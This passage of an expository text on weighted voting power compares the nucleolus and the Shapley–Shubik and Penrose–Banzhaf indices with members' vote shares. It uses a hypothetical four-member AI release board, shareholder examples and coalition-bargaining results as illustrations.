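The weights and the nucleolus can still agree when the rule is not constant-sum. In the EEC Council of 1958, the smallest winning coalitions were the three large countries, or two large countries and both medium ones. If each large country's share is l and each medium country's is m, these coalitions receive 3l and 2l + 2m, which are equal when l is twice m. The nucleolus is therefore 1/4 for each large country, 1/8 for each medium one and nothing for Luxembourg, in proportion to the votes of the five countries that had any power. For boards that fit neither case, Kurz and colleagues give a limit on the gap between votes and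 nucleolus, which is useful mainly when every member is small.

### Larger boards

With more members, one can find the nucleolus by solving a series of linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints. Elkind and Pasechnik (2008) set out the steps in *Computing the nucleolus of weighted voting games*. The first program finds e, the lowest value to which any division can bring the largest excess. If several divisions achieve this, the coalitions whose excess is e in all of them are fixed at e, and the second program minimises the largest excess among the rest. This continues until only one division is left. Each program removes at least one dimension of choice, so a board of n members needs at most n programs.

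At a quota of 51, the four-member board needs only one. Keeping the largest excess to 2/5 requires giving each winning coalition at least 3/5. B, C and D must then have at least 3/5 between them, which limits A to 2/5. Each of the three therefore needs at least 1/5 to bring its coalition with A up to 3/5. The only division that meets these conditions gives A 2/5 and B, C and D 1/5 each.

Elkind and colleagues give an example where one program is not enough. Five members have 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 votes, and the quota is 6. The three members with 2 votes can win together, and so can the two with 3 votes, so at least one of these camps gets no more than half the prize. Two of the divisions that hold the largest excess down to 1/2 are

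- 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/4 and 1/4
- 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

The first is the nucleolus because it gives every other winning coalition at least 7/12, while the second gives three more coalitions exactly half.

The programs grow quickly because each extra member doubles the number of coalitions, so twenty members can form more than a million. Elkind and colleagues prove that computing the nucleolus of a weighted voting game is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. Even checking whether a member's share is zero is hard, and a case similar to Luxembourg's shows why. If a member with a single vote joins a board with an even number of votes, and the quota is one more than half the original total, the new member receives something only if the others can split into two camps with exactly equal votes. Finding out whether a long list of large numbers can be split equally is a classic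 hard problem.

But computing the nucleolus is hard only if the numbers of votes are very large. Elkind and Pasechnik claimed to have an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of members and the largest number of votes (pseudo-polynomial time). A reviewer, Tamás Solymosi, pointed out a gap in the proof, because the last of their linear programs might have more than one solution. Pashkovich (2018), in *Computing the Nucleolus of Weighted Voting Games in Pseudo-polynomial Time*, closed the gap with a different series of programs that always ends in a single solution. The nucleolus is therefore easy to compute for an intergovernmental board with votes in whole percentages. For a company with billions of shares, an analyst might have to round the holdings first.

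### Why the nucleolus might measure power

The nucleolus, the division with the mildest complaints, has no obvious connection to power. Montero notes that the usual reading of it assumes all the members join one agreement, whereas a member's power over a prize is its average share across many possible outcomes, most of which leave someone out. The argument for using the nucleolus as a measure of power treats the shares as prices for the members' support.

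One version comes from lobbying. *Lobbying and Campaigning with Applications to the Measure of Power* (Young, 1977) and *The Nucleolus as a Noncooperative Game Solution* (Shubik and Young, 1978) are early works on it. In the version Montero describes, two lobbyists with different resources compete to buy votes, and the voters' equilibrium payoffs can equal the nucleolus. She adds that the game is very difficult to solve if the lobbyists have equal resources.

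A simplified case shows why the nucleolus appears. Suppose that a lobbyist who opposes a release has £1 million to offer the members for voting no. A second lobbyist, who wants the release, sees these offers and must match them for enough members to reach the quota. The members care only about the money. The first lobbyist should spread the £1 million so that the cheapest winning coalition costs as much as possible, which is the same problem as the first linear program. At a quota of 51:

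| How the first lobbyist spreads £1 million | Cheapest winning coalition | Cost to the second lobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | A with any other member | £500,000 |
| In proportion to votes | A and D, or B, C and D | £550,000 |
| In proportion to the nucleolus | A with any other member, or B, C and D | £600,000 |

At 67, the first lobbyist should offer the whole £1 million to A, since nobody can get a release approved without A.

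The prices change if the first lobbyist wants the release and the second wants to stop it. The second lobbyist then has to buy enough members to block, which at a quota of 67 means A alone, or B with either C or D. The first lobbyist's best defence is to offer A and B £500,000 each. B's support is therefore worth as much as A's to a lobbyist guarding against a veto, although it is worth nothing to one guarding against approval. At a quota of 51, the prices are the same in both cases, because any coalition that can block a proposal can also pass one. The nucleolus of the approval rule covers only the case of guarding against approval, so when the quota is above a simple majority, it can badly understate what a member's vote is worth.

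The other version comes from bargaining. In a model that the political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989, a randomly chosen member proposes how to divide the prize. If the proposal gets enough votes, the game ends. Otherwise, a proposer is again chosen at random. Members accept any offer at least as good as what they expect from continuing, so a proposer can win a member's vote by offering that expected payoff. Montero analyzes a case with the same winning coalitions as the four-member board at 51. Suppose the expected payoffs are 2/5 for A and 1/5 for each of the others. When A proposes, it gives one partner 1/5 and keeps 4/5. When B proposes, it can give A 2/5, or give C and D 1/5 each, and it keeps 3/5 either way.

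If each member is equally likely to propose, these prices hold when B, C and D each approach A two-thirds of the time. A then expects 1/4 × 4/5 from its own proposals and 3/4 × 2/3 × 2/5 from the others', for a total of 2/5. Montero shows that the nucleolus can arise this way as long as A proposes no more than half the time and the others are equally likely to propose.

The Shapley–Shubik shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6 work much less well as prices. B could buy C and D for 1/3 in total but would have to pay A 1/2, so nobody would approach A. A would then expect 1/2 only if it proposed exactly 3/5 of the time, and at any other frequency the prices could not last. With the nucleolus as prices, coalitions can form with probabilities that give each member the same 3/5 chance of being included, so no member is in greater demand than another.

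The model also supports the result for veto members. With one veto member and two others, the veto member expects the whole prize if it has any chance of proposing, because it loses nothing by waiting for its turn and the other two compete to be its partner. The assumption that waiting is harmless would not fit a board that needed to decide on a release quickly so well.

Montero also argues that the nucleolus handles some changes of quota better. If five members have 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1 votes, raising the quota from 6 to 8 gives the largest member a veto. Yet that member's Shapley–Shubik index falls from 60% to 55%, while its nucleolus share rises from 3/7 (about 43%) to 100%.

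These arguments make the nucleolus a serious alternative to the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of expected shares, but they don't show that it predicts bargaining outcomes in general. Montero's broadest result is that if each member's chance of proposing equals its nucleolus share, its expected payoff does too. She calls this "self-confirming", and the result does partly assume its conclusion. She also accepts that no index is right in general when members' chances of proposing are equal or proportional to their votes. Kurz and colleagues describe the laboratory evidence as mixed.

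### Whether a release is a prize

One objection is that the nucleolus has no bearing on votes to release a model. Montero defends it only for games in which the winners divide a fixed sum. The risks of a release fall on all the members however they voted, and if the board rejects the model, there is nothing to divide.

Members can, however, offer something other than the decision itself in exchange for votes. Computing power is closest to the fixed prize that the nucleolus divides, because the board can split it finely and chip hours given to one member cannot also go to another. Revenue is just as divisible, but members can bargain over it only if the charter has not already fixed their shares. Early access to a model fits less well. It is worth most to a member that has it exclusively, so its total value depends on how many members share it, whereas the nucleolus assumes that the prize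 is the same size whoever wins. Members could also trade promises about later votes, but a promise is worth only as much as the vote will be worth when the promise falls due, and someone must be able to enforce it.

This reply seems right for whatever the members can actually trade, which may be a small part of what is at stake. Suppose that a release is worth 100 in total, that the charter divides 80 of this by investment, and that the winning coalition can divide the remaining 20 as it likes. If the nucleolus governs the 20, the members receive:

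| Member | Investment | Total received, quota 51 | Total received, quota 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 44 | 56 |
| B | 25 | 24 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| D | 10 | 12 | 8 |

With a quota of 51, the totals are close to the investments, although the nucleolus alone gives D twice its share. With a quota of 67, the gap is larger, but A's share of the total is still far below the 100% that the nucleolus alone would give it. Fixing more of the proceeds in the charter would narrow the gap further.

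Even these figures for 67 may overstate A's advantage. To get all of the 20, A must convince the others that it would rather block the release than settle for less, even though it would lose the 36 that the charter guarantees it by blocking. And if D believes that the model could do it serious harm, even the whole 20 may not be enough to win its vote. The nucleolus leaves out both considerations because it assumes that members care only about their share of the prize.

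The lobbying argument depends less on the decision being divisible, because an outsider can divide money among the members even when the vote is a plain yes or no. *Sequential Legislative Lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2009), for instance, models lobbying in a legislature that votes between two alternatives. The nucleolus may therefore help an analyst judge which members of a release board would attract the most outside pressure, provided the analyst also works out the prices for blocking.

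The nucleolus can be seriously misleading about members' influence over the risks. Montero discusses an example from Philip Straffin in which two bodies must both approve a proposal. For a release decision, the first could be a safety council of four members with one vote each and a quota of two, and the second could be the four-member board with a quota of 51. If everyone votes by coin toss, each council member is decisive with probability 12/64, slightly more than the 11/64 for B, C or D. But any two council members can replace the other two, so competition drives their share to zero, and the nucleolus gives the entire prize to the board. Someone who judged this charter by the nucleolus alone would conclude that the safety council had no power.

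## When does power match voting weight?

None of the measures gives every member of the four-member board power in proportion to its investment. Larger bodies can come much closer to proportionality. Peleg's theorem ensures that the nucleolus matches a suitable set of votes under some voting rules, but those votes may differ from the ones in the charter. Most known guarantees for the charter's votes require many members, none with a large share.

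### A limit on the gap

We can measure the mismatch by adding up the absolute differences between each member's share of the votes and its nucleolus share. The total is 0 if the two shares match for every member, and it cannot exceed 2. For the four-member board with a quota of 51, the differences are 5, 5, 0 and 10 percentage points, so the total is 0.2. With a quota of 67, A's nucleolus share is 100% and the total rises to 1.1.

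Kurz and colleagues prove that for any weighted voting rule with a nucleolus,

gap ≤ 2w₁ / min(q, 1 − q).

Here w₁ is the largest member's share of the votes, q is the quota as a share of all votes, and min(q, 1 − q) is the smaller of q and 1 − q. The limit is lowest when the quota is one half and rises as the quota moves towards 0 or 1.

| Largest share of votes | Fewest possible members | Limit on the gap, quota one half | Limit on the gap, quota two-thirds |
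|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3 | 1.8 | none below 2 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5% | 40 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 1.67% | 60 | 0.07 | 0.1 |

To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, a board that decides by half the votes therefore needs at least 40 members, and one that decides by two-thirds needs at least 60. For the four-member board, the limit is 1.8 at a quota of one half (which has the same winning coalitions as a quota of 51). This limit is nearly useless because no gap can exceed 2. The board's actual gap is 0.2. The formula gives a limit below 2 only if the largest member can neither pass nor block a proposal alone.

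The proof starts with a division of the prize in proportion to votes, which gives every winning coalition at least the quota, q. The nucleolus makes the smallest share that any winning coalition receives as large as possible, so it must also give every winning coalition at least q. Suppose that the quota is one half, that nobody has more than 1% of the votes, and that members who together have 60% of the votes receive 10% less than their proportional share. If these members join a coalition one at a time, starting with those who receive least per vote, the coalition will have at most 51% of the votes when it first becomes large enough to win, because the last member adds at most 1%. It would then receive at most 0.9 × 51%, or about 46% of the prize, which is less than the required 50%. By the same arithmetic, these members can receive at most about 2% less than their proportional share.

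If the underpaid members have too few votes to win alone, the coalition must also include some overpaid ones. This reduces the saving, which is why the formula includes 1 − q. In both cases, the only slack is the coalition's votes above the quota, which cannot exceed the largest member's votes.

No measure of power could have a much better guarantee. *Approximating power by weights* (Kurz, 2018) shows that for any quota and any largest share, two boards with enough members can have the same winning coalitions but substantially different votes. A measure that depends only on which coalitions win must give both boards the same power, so it cannot match the votes on both. The unavoidable gap is at least a tenth of w₁ / min(q, 1 − q), up to a maximum of 0.2. Better proofs could therefore lower the 2 in the formula but could not remove the largest share or the quota.

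The quota matters even when every member is small. Suppose that 50 members have 1.5% of the votes each, another 50 have 0.5% each, and the charter requires unanimity. Every member then has a veto, so the nucleolus gives each 1% of the prize, and the gap is 0.5.

The formula is also useful for analyzing companies because it uses only the quota and the largest shareholding. Kurz notes that small shareholdings are often unknown or change constantly, which would make an exact calculation impossible.

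### Comparing two members

Even when the total gap is small, the error for one small member can be large relative to its share. If the gap is 0.1, no member's share of power can be off by more than 5 percentage points, because any share that some members lose goes to others. But on a board of 40 members with 2.5% each, 5 points is twice a member's entire share, so the limit on the gap alone does not rule out a member having no power.

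Kurz and colleagues therefore also ask whether a member with twice as many votes receives twice as much of the prize. They consider increasingly large boards in which each member's share of the votes shrinks towards zero and the quota stays away from 0% and 100%. They call a member *regular* if the members with its number of votes, counted together, always hold at least some fixed share of the total, such as 5%, however large the board becomes. For any two regular members, the ratio of their shares of the prize under the nucleolus approaches the ratio of their votes.

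This follows because the gap shrinks to zero. Members with equal votes receive equal shares of the prize. If a group with 5% of the votes kept receiving 10% less than its proportional share, the gap could never fall below 0.005. The group's error must therefore shrink too.

A member that is not regular may never settle down. Kurz and colleagues give the example

[(2n − 1)/2; 1, 2, …, 2],

where the number before the semicolon is the quota and the others are the votes of n members. One member has a single vote and all the rest have two. With ten members, the quota is 9.5 out of 19. Five of the larger members have ten votes and can win, while four of them have eight and would still fall short with the small member's help. The small member is therefore powerless. With eleven members, the quota is 10.5 out of 21. Five larger members now have ten votes and need one more, which the small member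 can supply as well as anyone else. Its nucleolus share is 1/11, the same as everyone else's.

As the board grows, the small member's share alternates between nothing and an equal share, and never approaches half of a larger member's share. The total gap still shrinks because the small member accounts for less and less of the total. Luxembourg was powerless in 1958 for a similar reason, and the example shows that adding more members of the same kind would not reliably have helped. Results of this type are known as *Penrose's limit theorem*, whose strongest form would cover every pair of members with votes, according to *Ready for the design of voting rules?* (2014). The example shows that this form is false for the nucleolus.

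### When the match is exact

The nucleolus can also equal the vote shares exactly on a board of finite size. Kurz and colleagues prove that it does if all the votes are whole numbers and

min(q, 1 − q) · m° > 2t · w₁².

In this formula, w₁ is the largest member's number of votes rather than its share. The quota q is still a share of the total, t is the number of different vote sizes on the board, and m° is the number of members with the rarest vote size.

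In their example, 300 members have four votes each, 300 have three and 300 have two. The quota is 1,500 of the 2,700 votes. The smaller of q and 1 − q is 4/9, so the left side is 4/9 × 300, or about 133. The right side is 2 × 3 × 4² = 96. The condition holds, and each member's nucleolus share is exactly its share of the votes. Peleg's theorem doesn't cover this board, because the votes can't be rewritten so that all the smallest winning coalitions have the same total.

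The condition can never hold if any member has a number of votes that no other member has. Then m° is 1, and since min(q, 1 − q) is at most one half, the left side is at most one half. The right side is at least 2, because t and w₁ are both at least 1. The condition therefore fails for the four-member board, where all four stakes differ. It also fails for the simpler version with 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes, even though Peleg's theorem shows that the nucleolus matches those votes, so failing the condition does not prove a mismatch.

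A board can meet the condition if it has enough copies of each member. To *replicate* a board r times, we replace each member with r members that have the same votes and multiply the quota by r. The stakes of 45, 25, 20 and 10 are in the ratio 9 : 5 : 4 : 2, so the right side of the condition is 2 × 4 × 9² = 648. With a quota of one half, the board needs 1,297 copies of each member, or 5,188 members in all, to guarantee an exact match.

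Fewer copies may be enough for an exact match. For members with four, three and two votes under simple majority, the condition requires 193 of each, but Kurz and colleagues report that two of each are enough. They also warn against expecting a much simpler rule, citing an example they credit to Montero. In it, five members have four votes each, the others have one vote each, and the quota is 58%. The nucleolus matches the votes when there are six or eight one-vote members, but when there are seven it assigns them zero, although they have 7 of the 27 votes.

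The reason is the proportion of each kind of member required to form a winning coalition with a small combined share of the prize. With seven small members, three large members and four small ones can supply the 16 votes required. That coalition includes three-fifths of the large members but only four-sevenths of the small ones, so moving some of the prize from the large members to the small ones would leave it worse off. With six or eight small members, the coalition would include four of the six or five of the eight. Both fractions are more than three-fifths, so the small members keep a positive share.

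Replication also changes the voting rule. On the four-member board with a quota of 51, B, C and D are interchangeable, but with two copies of each member and a quota of 102, they no longer are. Both As and a C win with 110 votes, while both As and a D lose with 100. One A, both Bs and a D win with 105, but replacing one B with a C lowers the total to 100, and they lose. At a quota of 67, A has a veto on the original board, but neither copy of A has one on the replicated board, because the other seven members have 155 of the 200 votes and need only 134. A result about the replicated board may therefore be weak evidence about the original one.

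### The Shapley–Shubik and Penrose–Banzhaf indices

The Shapley–Shubik index behaves much like the nucleolus on large boards. The game theorist Abraham Neyman proved in 1982 that the gap between the index and the vote shares falls below any chosen tolerance if the largest share is small enough and the quota is far enough from 0 and 100%, relative to that share. The theorem gives no specific thresholds for either condition. Kurz (2018), in *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index*, conjectures that the gap is at most 5w₁ / min(q, 1 − q), where w₁ is the largest share and q is the quota. He found no exception among weighted voting rules with up to nine members, when each rule is written with the smallest whole-number votes that produce it. If the conjecture is right, using it to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 at a quota of one half would require a largest share of at most 1%,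 and so at least 100 members.

The Penrose–Banzhaf index is less reliable. Penrose's work of 1952 implies that when half the votes are enough to pass a proposal, the ratio of two members' power approaches the ratio of their votes as the number of members grows. Lindner (2008), in *A Special Case of Penrose's Limit Theorem When Abstention Is Allowed*, points out that Penrose gave no rigorous proof and that the claim has counterexamples. In 2004, Lindner and Machover proved a version with stricter conditions:

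- The quota is half the votes.
- All members' votes are whole numbers from a fixed, finite list.
- The numbers that keep recurring as the board grows have no common factor above 1.
- The members with each recurring number together keep at least some fixed share of the total.

The ratio of power then approaches the ratio of votes for any two members whose numbers of votes keep recurring.

The fixed list matters because it limits how many times more votes the largest member can have than the smallest. Kurz describes a board without this limit, on which 23 members have 242 votes each and 2,662 members have one vote each. Although no member has more than 3% of the votes, each large member has more than 1,500 times the Penrose–Banzhaf power of a small one. The gap between Penrose–Banzhaf power and votes is at least 0.2, while the gap for the nucleolus is at most 0.12. In another example, a single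 large member's share of the votes shrinks towards zero while its share of the Penrose–Banzhaf power approaches 100%.

Power can also fail to match voting weight when the quota isn't one half. Suppose half the members have two votes each and the other half have one. As the board grows, the gap between Penrose–Banzhaf power and voting weight disappears only if the quota is exactly one half. At a quota of two-thirds, the gap settles at about 0.02, which hardly matters in practice. But it approaches one-third as the quota nears unanimity, where all members have equal power regardless of their votes.

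Lindner calls the counterexamples "atypical, contrived exceptions" and says that power is usually close to votes when there are many members and the weights are not too skewed. The American Electoral College, treated as 51 blocs with 538 votes and a quota of 270, supports this view:

| Bloc | Share of votes | Shapley–Shubik | Normalised Penrose–Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (55 votes) | 10.2% | 11.0% | 11.4% |
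| A state with 10 votes | 1.86% | 1.82% | 1.82% |
| A state with 3 votes | 0.56% | 0.54% | 0.55% |

The total gap is about 0.024 by Shapley–Shubik and 0.026 by Penrose–Banzhaf. The formula for the nucleolus guarantees only that its gap is at most 0.41 here. Power in real bodies can thus match voting weight far more closely than the general guarantees suggest. Lindner also proves a version of Penrose's theorem for voting rules that let members abstain. With abstention, the gap for the Electoral College is about 0.018.

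Lindner's judgement seems right for a large intergovernmental consortium whose stakes are spread like the Electoral College's votes, but it is less convincing for a company with one main shareholder and many small ones, as in Kurz's example.

### Bargaining in proportion to votes

Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2005), in *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting*, reach a similar result for bargaining over a prize. Using the Baron–Ferejohn model, in which proposers are chosen at random, they find that each member's expected payoff is proportional to its votes.

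The argument is that competition equalizes members' expected payoffs per vote. If a member with two votes requires a larger share of the payoff than two members with one vote each require together, proposers will choose the two small members instead. The large member then receives fewer offers, and its expected payoff falls until payoffs per vote are equal. Standard power indices ignore this because they count coalitions regardless of how much their members require.

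This result can fail when members' chances to propose don't match their votes. *Legislative Bargaining Under Weighted Voting* (Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere 2001), an earlier working paper, assumes that every member is equally likely to propose. Suppose that 40 members have 200 votes between them, 100 votes are enough to pass a proposal, and one member has a single vote, or 0.5% of the total. That member proposes once in 40 times. When it does, it can win the other 99 votes it needs by offering members shares of the prize proportional to their votes. This takes 49.5% of the prize and leaves it the rest. From its own proposals alone, it therefore receives at least 1.26% of the prize on average, more than twice its share of the votes. If members instead propose with a probability proportional to their votes, the working paper finds that proportional payoffs are possible again. A release board's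 charter could therefore have a large effect on bargaining by stating who may propose.

The 2005 proof also relies on replication, and the number of copies a board needs is not specified. Its conclusion follows from the exact match that Kurz and colleagues prove for replicated boards and Montero's earlier result that members receive their nucleolus shares if they propose with probabilities equal to those shares. The 2005 proof and the exact match are therefore not independent evidence that power follows votes.

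In *Proportional payoffs in legislative bargaining with weighted voting*, Montero finds the exact condition for payoffs to be proportional to votes on a board of any size, assuming that members propose in proportion to their votes. If members accept shares proportional to their votes, a proposer keeps the most by forming a winning coalition with the fewest votes. Payoffs can be proportional only if these coalitions can form with probabilities that give every member the same chance of being included. Otherwise, some members are in too much demand to keep accepting proportional shares.

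The four-member board fails this test with the charter's votes and a quota of 51. The winning coalitions with the fewest votes are A with D, and B with C and D, at 55 votes each. Only D is in both, so payoffs cannot be proportional to investment. The board passes if we rewrite the votes as 2, 1, 1 and 1, but proportional payoffs then mean that B expects no more than D. Montero notes that parties' raw seat numbers have almost no chance of meeting this condition. Like Snyder and colleagues, she uses the smallest whole-number votes that produce the same winning coalitions. "Proportional to votes" in this literature therefore does not usually mean proportional to stake.

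Even the rewritten votes can fail to match power. Montero's example is a board whose members have 3, 2, 2 and 1 votes, with a quota of 5. The member with three votes needs one of the members with two, while the smallest member can help to win only if both of the middle members join it. The largest and smallest members therefore both need votes from the middle members.

| Votes | Share of votes | Expected payoff |
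|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37.5% | 35.7% |
| 2 (each of two members) | 25% | 28.6% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 7.1% |

To see how often this happens, Montero applied the test to 378 observations of coalition governments in 14 countries between 1946 and 2001. The model predicts proportional payoffs in 69% of them, or about 59% without trivial cases, such as those where one party has a majority. By country, the figure ranges from 28% in Italy to 100% in Australia and Austria. When the test fails, many of the larger parties still have expected payoffs close to their share, but the smallest often have far less, in some cases only about 43% of it. All of these payoffs are the model's predictions, not measurements of what the parties received.

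Other bargaining procedures may need equally strict conditions. In the model of *Demand Bargaining and Proportional Payoffs in Legislatures*, members state their demands in turn, starting with the one with the most votes. Payoffs are proportional to votes if the rule meets the two conditions of Peleg's theorem, but only members of the coalition that forms receive anything.

A failed test doesn't always mean a large error. Montero describes a board with a quota of 20, where five members have five votes each and nine have one vote each. A one-vote member has 2.9% of the votes and expects 2.7% of the prize, although its nucleolus share is zero. Adding or removing one such member would make the expected payoffs exactly proportional.

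## Where do large or uneven stakes break the match?

A member with 40% of the votes can have nearly all the power or much less than 40% of it, depending on how the other members divide the remaining votes. For example, two bodies might each have 101 votes and a quota of 51. In one, a single member has 40 votes and 61 members have one vote each. In the other, two members have 40 votes each and 21 members have one each.

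| Measure | One large member, facing 61 small ones | Each of two large members, facing 21 small ones | Those 21 small members together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 39.6% | 39.6% | 20.8% |
| Nucleolus | 39.6% | 25.6% | 48.8% |
| Shapley–Shubik | 64.5% | 26.1% | 47.8% |
| Normalised Penrose–Banzhaf | over 99.9% | 17.5% | 64.9% |

A single large member is decisive whenever between 11 and 50 of the 61 small members vote yes. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, any number of small members from 0 to 61 is equally likely to come before the large member in the voting order, so the large member is pivotal in 40 of 62 cases. If each small member instead votes by coin toss, about 30 of them vote yes on average, and the large member is decisive in all but about one in ten million votes.

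The nucleolus matches the votes here because both conditions of Peleg's theorem hold. The total is odd, so exactly one side always wins, and every winning coalition with no superfluous member has exactly 51 votes. Forty small members also have as many votes as the large one and can replace it, so it cannot demand a larger share per vote than they do.

Two large members reduce each other's power. When they agree, they have 80 votes and the small members can't change the result. When they disagree, the side with at least 11 of the 21 small members wins. If every member votes by coin toss, the large members disagree half the time, and each is decisive in only half of all votes, compared with nearly all votes for the single large member.

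The same coalitions would win if each large member had 11 votes and the quota were 22 out of 43, so each has 29 votes that add nothing to its power. If both invested ten times as much and had 400 votes each, their power would stay the same, provided a simple majority could still pass a proposal. *Neural Payoff Machines* (2022) gives a smaller example of this effect, in which three members have 49, 49 and 2 votes and the quota is 50. Any two of them can win, so each has a third of the power by the Shapley–Shubik index.

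The result for two large members depends heavily on their having equal votes. Suppose instead that one has 45 votes and the other 35, while the 21 small members and the quota stay the same.

| Measure | Member with 45 votes | Member with 35 votes | 21 small members together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 44.6% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| Nucleolus | 37.2% | 14.0% | 48.8% |
| Shapley–Shubik | 53.8% | 8.3% | 37.9% |
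| Normalised Penrose–Banzhaf | 85.4% | 1.2% | 13.4% |

Moving five votes from one of the two large members to the other roughly doubles the larger one's Shapley–Shubik power and cuts the smaller one's by two-thirds. When the two disagree, the larger one then needs the support of only 6 of the 21 small members, while its rival needs 16. On a release board with two main investors, each would have a strong reason to stay slightly ahead of the other, even if neither gained much when both invested more.

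### Very many small members

A company with one or two main shareholders can have thousands of small ones. Milnor and Shapley (1978), in *Values of Large Games II*, studied voting games with a few major players and infinitely many minor ones. They called the minor players an "ocean" to suggest a complete lack of order or cohesion. Shapiro and Shapley (1978) proved in *Values of Large Games, I* that when a block of votes breaks up into ever smaller pieces, the other players' power converges to a limit, so the model approximates large finite bodies.

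For one large holder with a share w of the votes and a quota of one half, the limit is simple:

Shapley–Shubik index = w / (1 − w), for w below one half.

This generalises the earlier example of a member with 20% of the votes and about 25% of the power. The large holder has a share w of the votes, and the small holders, who together have the remaining 1 − w, join gradually. The large holder is pivotal if it arrives when the small holders who have already joined hold between ½ − w and ½ of all votes, which is a range of length w out of a total length of 1 − w.

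| Large holder's share of votes | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 25.0% |
| 30% | 42.9% |
| 40% | 66.7% |
| 49% | 96.1% |
| Just over 50% | 100% |

The measures differ on how much the last few shares before a majority are worth. A holder that goes from 49% to 51% of the votes gains only about 4 percentage points of power by Shapley–Shubik. It gains almost nothing by the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index, because with enough small holders it already had nearly all the power. By the nucleolus, its share of power jumps from 49% to 100% if the small holders all have equal votes. That jump makes sense if the small holders might organise, because together they can outvote a holder with 49% but not one with 51%.

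*Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2025) applies the same model to blockchains, where people pool their digital coins to qualify for a reward and then divide it. Its formulas also cover other quotas. With a quota of two-thirds, a holder of 40% has a veto because the small holders have only 60% between them. The holder's Shapley–Shubik index is (1/3) / 0.6, or 55.6%. At a quota of one half, the same holder has no veto but a higher index, 66.7%, because it less often joins too early to complete a winning coalition.

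They also give a formula for two large holders. If the two have shares w₁ and w₂ that add up to at least half the votes, neither has a majority and the quota is one half, it simplifies to

Shapley–Shubik index of the first = ((½ − w₂) / (1 − w₁ − w₂))².

The numerator of the fraction is the other large holder's distance from a majority. With shares of 45% and 30%, the larger holder has 64% of the power and the smaller one has 4%. If the two have equal shares, each has 25% of the power, whether it owns 26% or 49% of the votes. By the same reasoning, two holders with 20% of the votes each have about 22% of the power. Two equal large holders therefore have more power than their share of the votes when each owns less than a quarter, and less power than their share when each owns more than a quarter.

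These figures assume that a large holder is equally likely to join at any point in the stream. Hart's *Values of Mixed Games* finds that the Shapley value can generally be extended to such games in infinitely many ways, corresponding to different ways of placing the large players among the small ones. At a quota of one half, a single large holder would always be pivotal if it always joined when half the small holders had done so, and never if it always joined first or last. The Penrose–Banzhaf index is so high because it assumes that holders vote by coin toss, which has much the same effect as the large holder joining at the halfway point.

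Evidence from companies favours the higher figures when control means influence. Leech (2002), in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, calculated the Shapley–Shubik and Penrose–Banzhaf indices for shareholders in a large sample of British companies. He knew only the largest holdings in each company, so he calculated each index twice, once assuming that the fewest possible people owned the remaining shares and once assuming that a vast number of tiny holders did. He then compared the results with the conclusions of case studies and experts about when a large shareholder effectively controls a company. Shapley–Shubik failed his tests, but he found no reason to reject Penrose–Banzhaf.

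Leech's comparison is indirect because nobody observes power itself. Large shareholders often pressure managers in private, and many fund managers with substantial holdings have avoided voting altogether. Leech also excludes votes on how to divide profits, since an index near 1 would absurdly imply that a minority shareholder could take everything. His results are therefore good evidence about who influences a company's decisions, but they provide little evidence about how members of a consortium would divide a prize.

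### How large the mismatch can get

Kurz calculates the most power that a member can have without being a dictator. In a body of n members, the maximum is

- (n − 1) / n by the Shapley–Shubik index
- (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) / (2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 2) by the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index.

These are 75% and 70% for four members and 90% and 98.3% for ten, and both approach 100% as membership grows. The nucleolus gives more than half the prize only to a sole veto member.

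A member reaches both maxima if it has a veto and needs only one other member, no matter which, to pass a motion. On the four-member board with a quota of 51, A would meet both conditions if its stake rose from 45 to 50 and the others' combined stake fell to 50.

| A's stake, quota 51 | Nucleolus | Shapley–Shubik | Normalised Penrose–Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 100% | 75% | 70% |
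| 51 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A few percentage points of investment near the halfway mark can thus matter far more than the same amount elsewhere. If A's stake rose from 30 to 35 and B's fell from 40 to 35, with C at 20 and D at 10, A and B would become interchangeable.

Kurz's limits concern one member's power but not its votes. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, compare the two. They call members with one vote small and members with more than one vote big, and divide the big members' combined power by their combined share of the votes. The largest possible ratio depends on the measure:

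- By the Shapley–Shubik index, it is 2.
- By the Deegan–Packel index, it is between 2 and 3. This index treats every winning coalition without a superfluous member as equally likely and divides the prize equally within it.
- By the Penrose–Banzhaf index, there is no limit.

The limit of 2 is easy to approach. A member with 51 votes facing 50 members with one vote each is a dictator at a quota of 51, so it has all the power with just over half the votes. Gafni and colleagues describe a member with 3,200 votes facing 64,000 members with one vote each. At a quota of one half, that member has nearly 100% of the power on the Penrose–Banzhaf index with less than 5% of the votes.

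None of these measures guarantees large members a minimum share of the power. If one member with 40 votes faces 40 members with one vote each and the board requires unanimity, all 41 members have equal power. The large member has half the votes but about 2.4% of the power. A charter could therefore take away most of a large investor's share of the power by requiring unanimity, without changing its votes.

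Gafni and colleagues prove that a member's Shapley–Shubik index is at most its number of votes divided by the number of members. If a member with 40 votes moves back through a fixed order of the others, each step puts at least one more vote ahead of it. It is pivotal only when the votes ahead of it equal one of the 40 whole numbers just below the quota, so it can be pivotal in at most 40 positions. In the body with one large member, the limit is 40/62, which is exactly that member's power. In the body with two large members, the limit is 40/23, which adds no constraint because the index can never exceed 1.

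These limits are less useful for a release board with few members. On the four-member board, everyone has more than one vote, so every member counts as big. Together they have all the votes and all the power, so the ratio between the two is 1 even if each member's power is far out of proportion to its stake.

### Members that vote together

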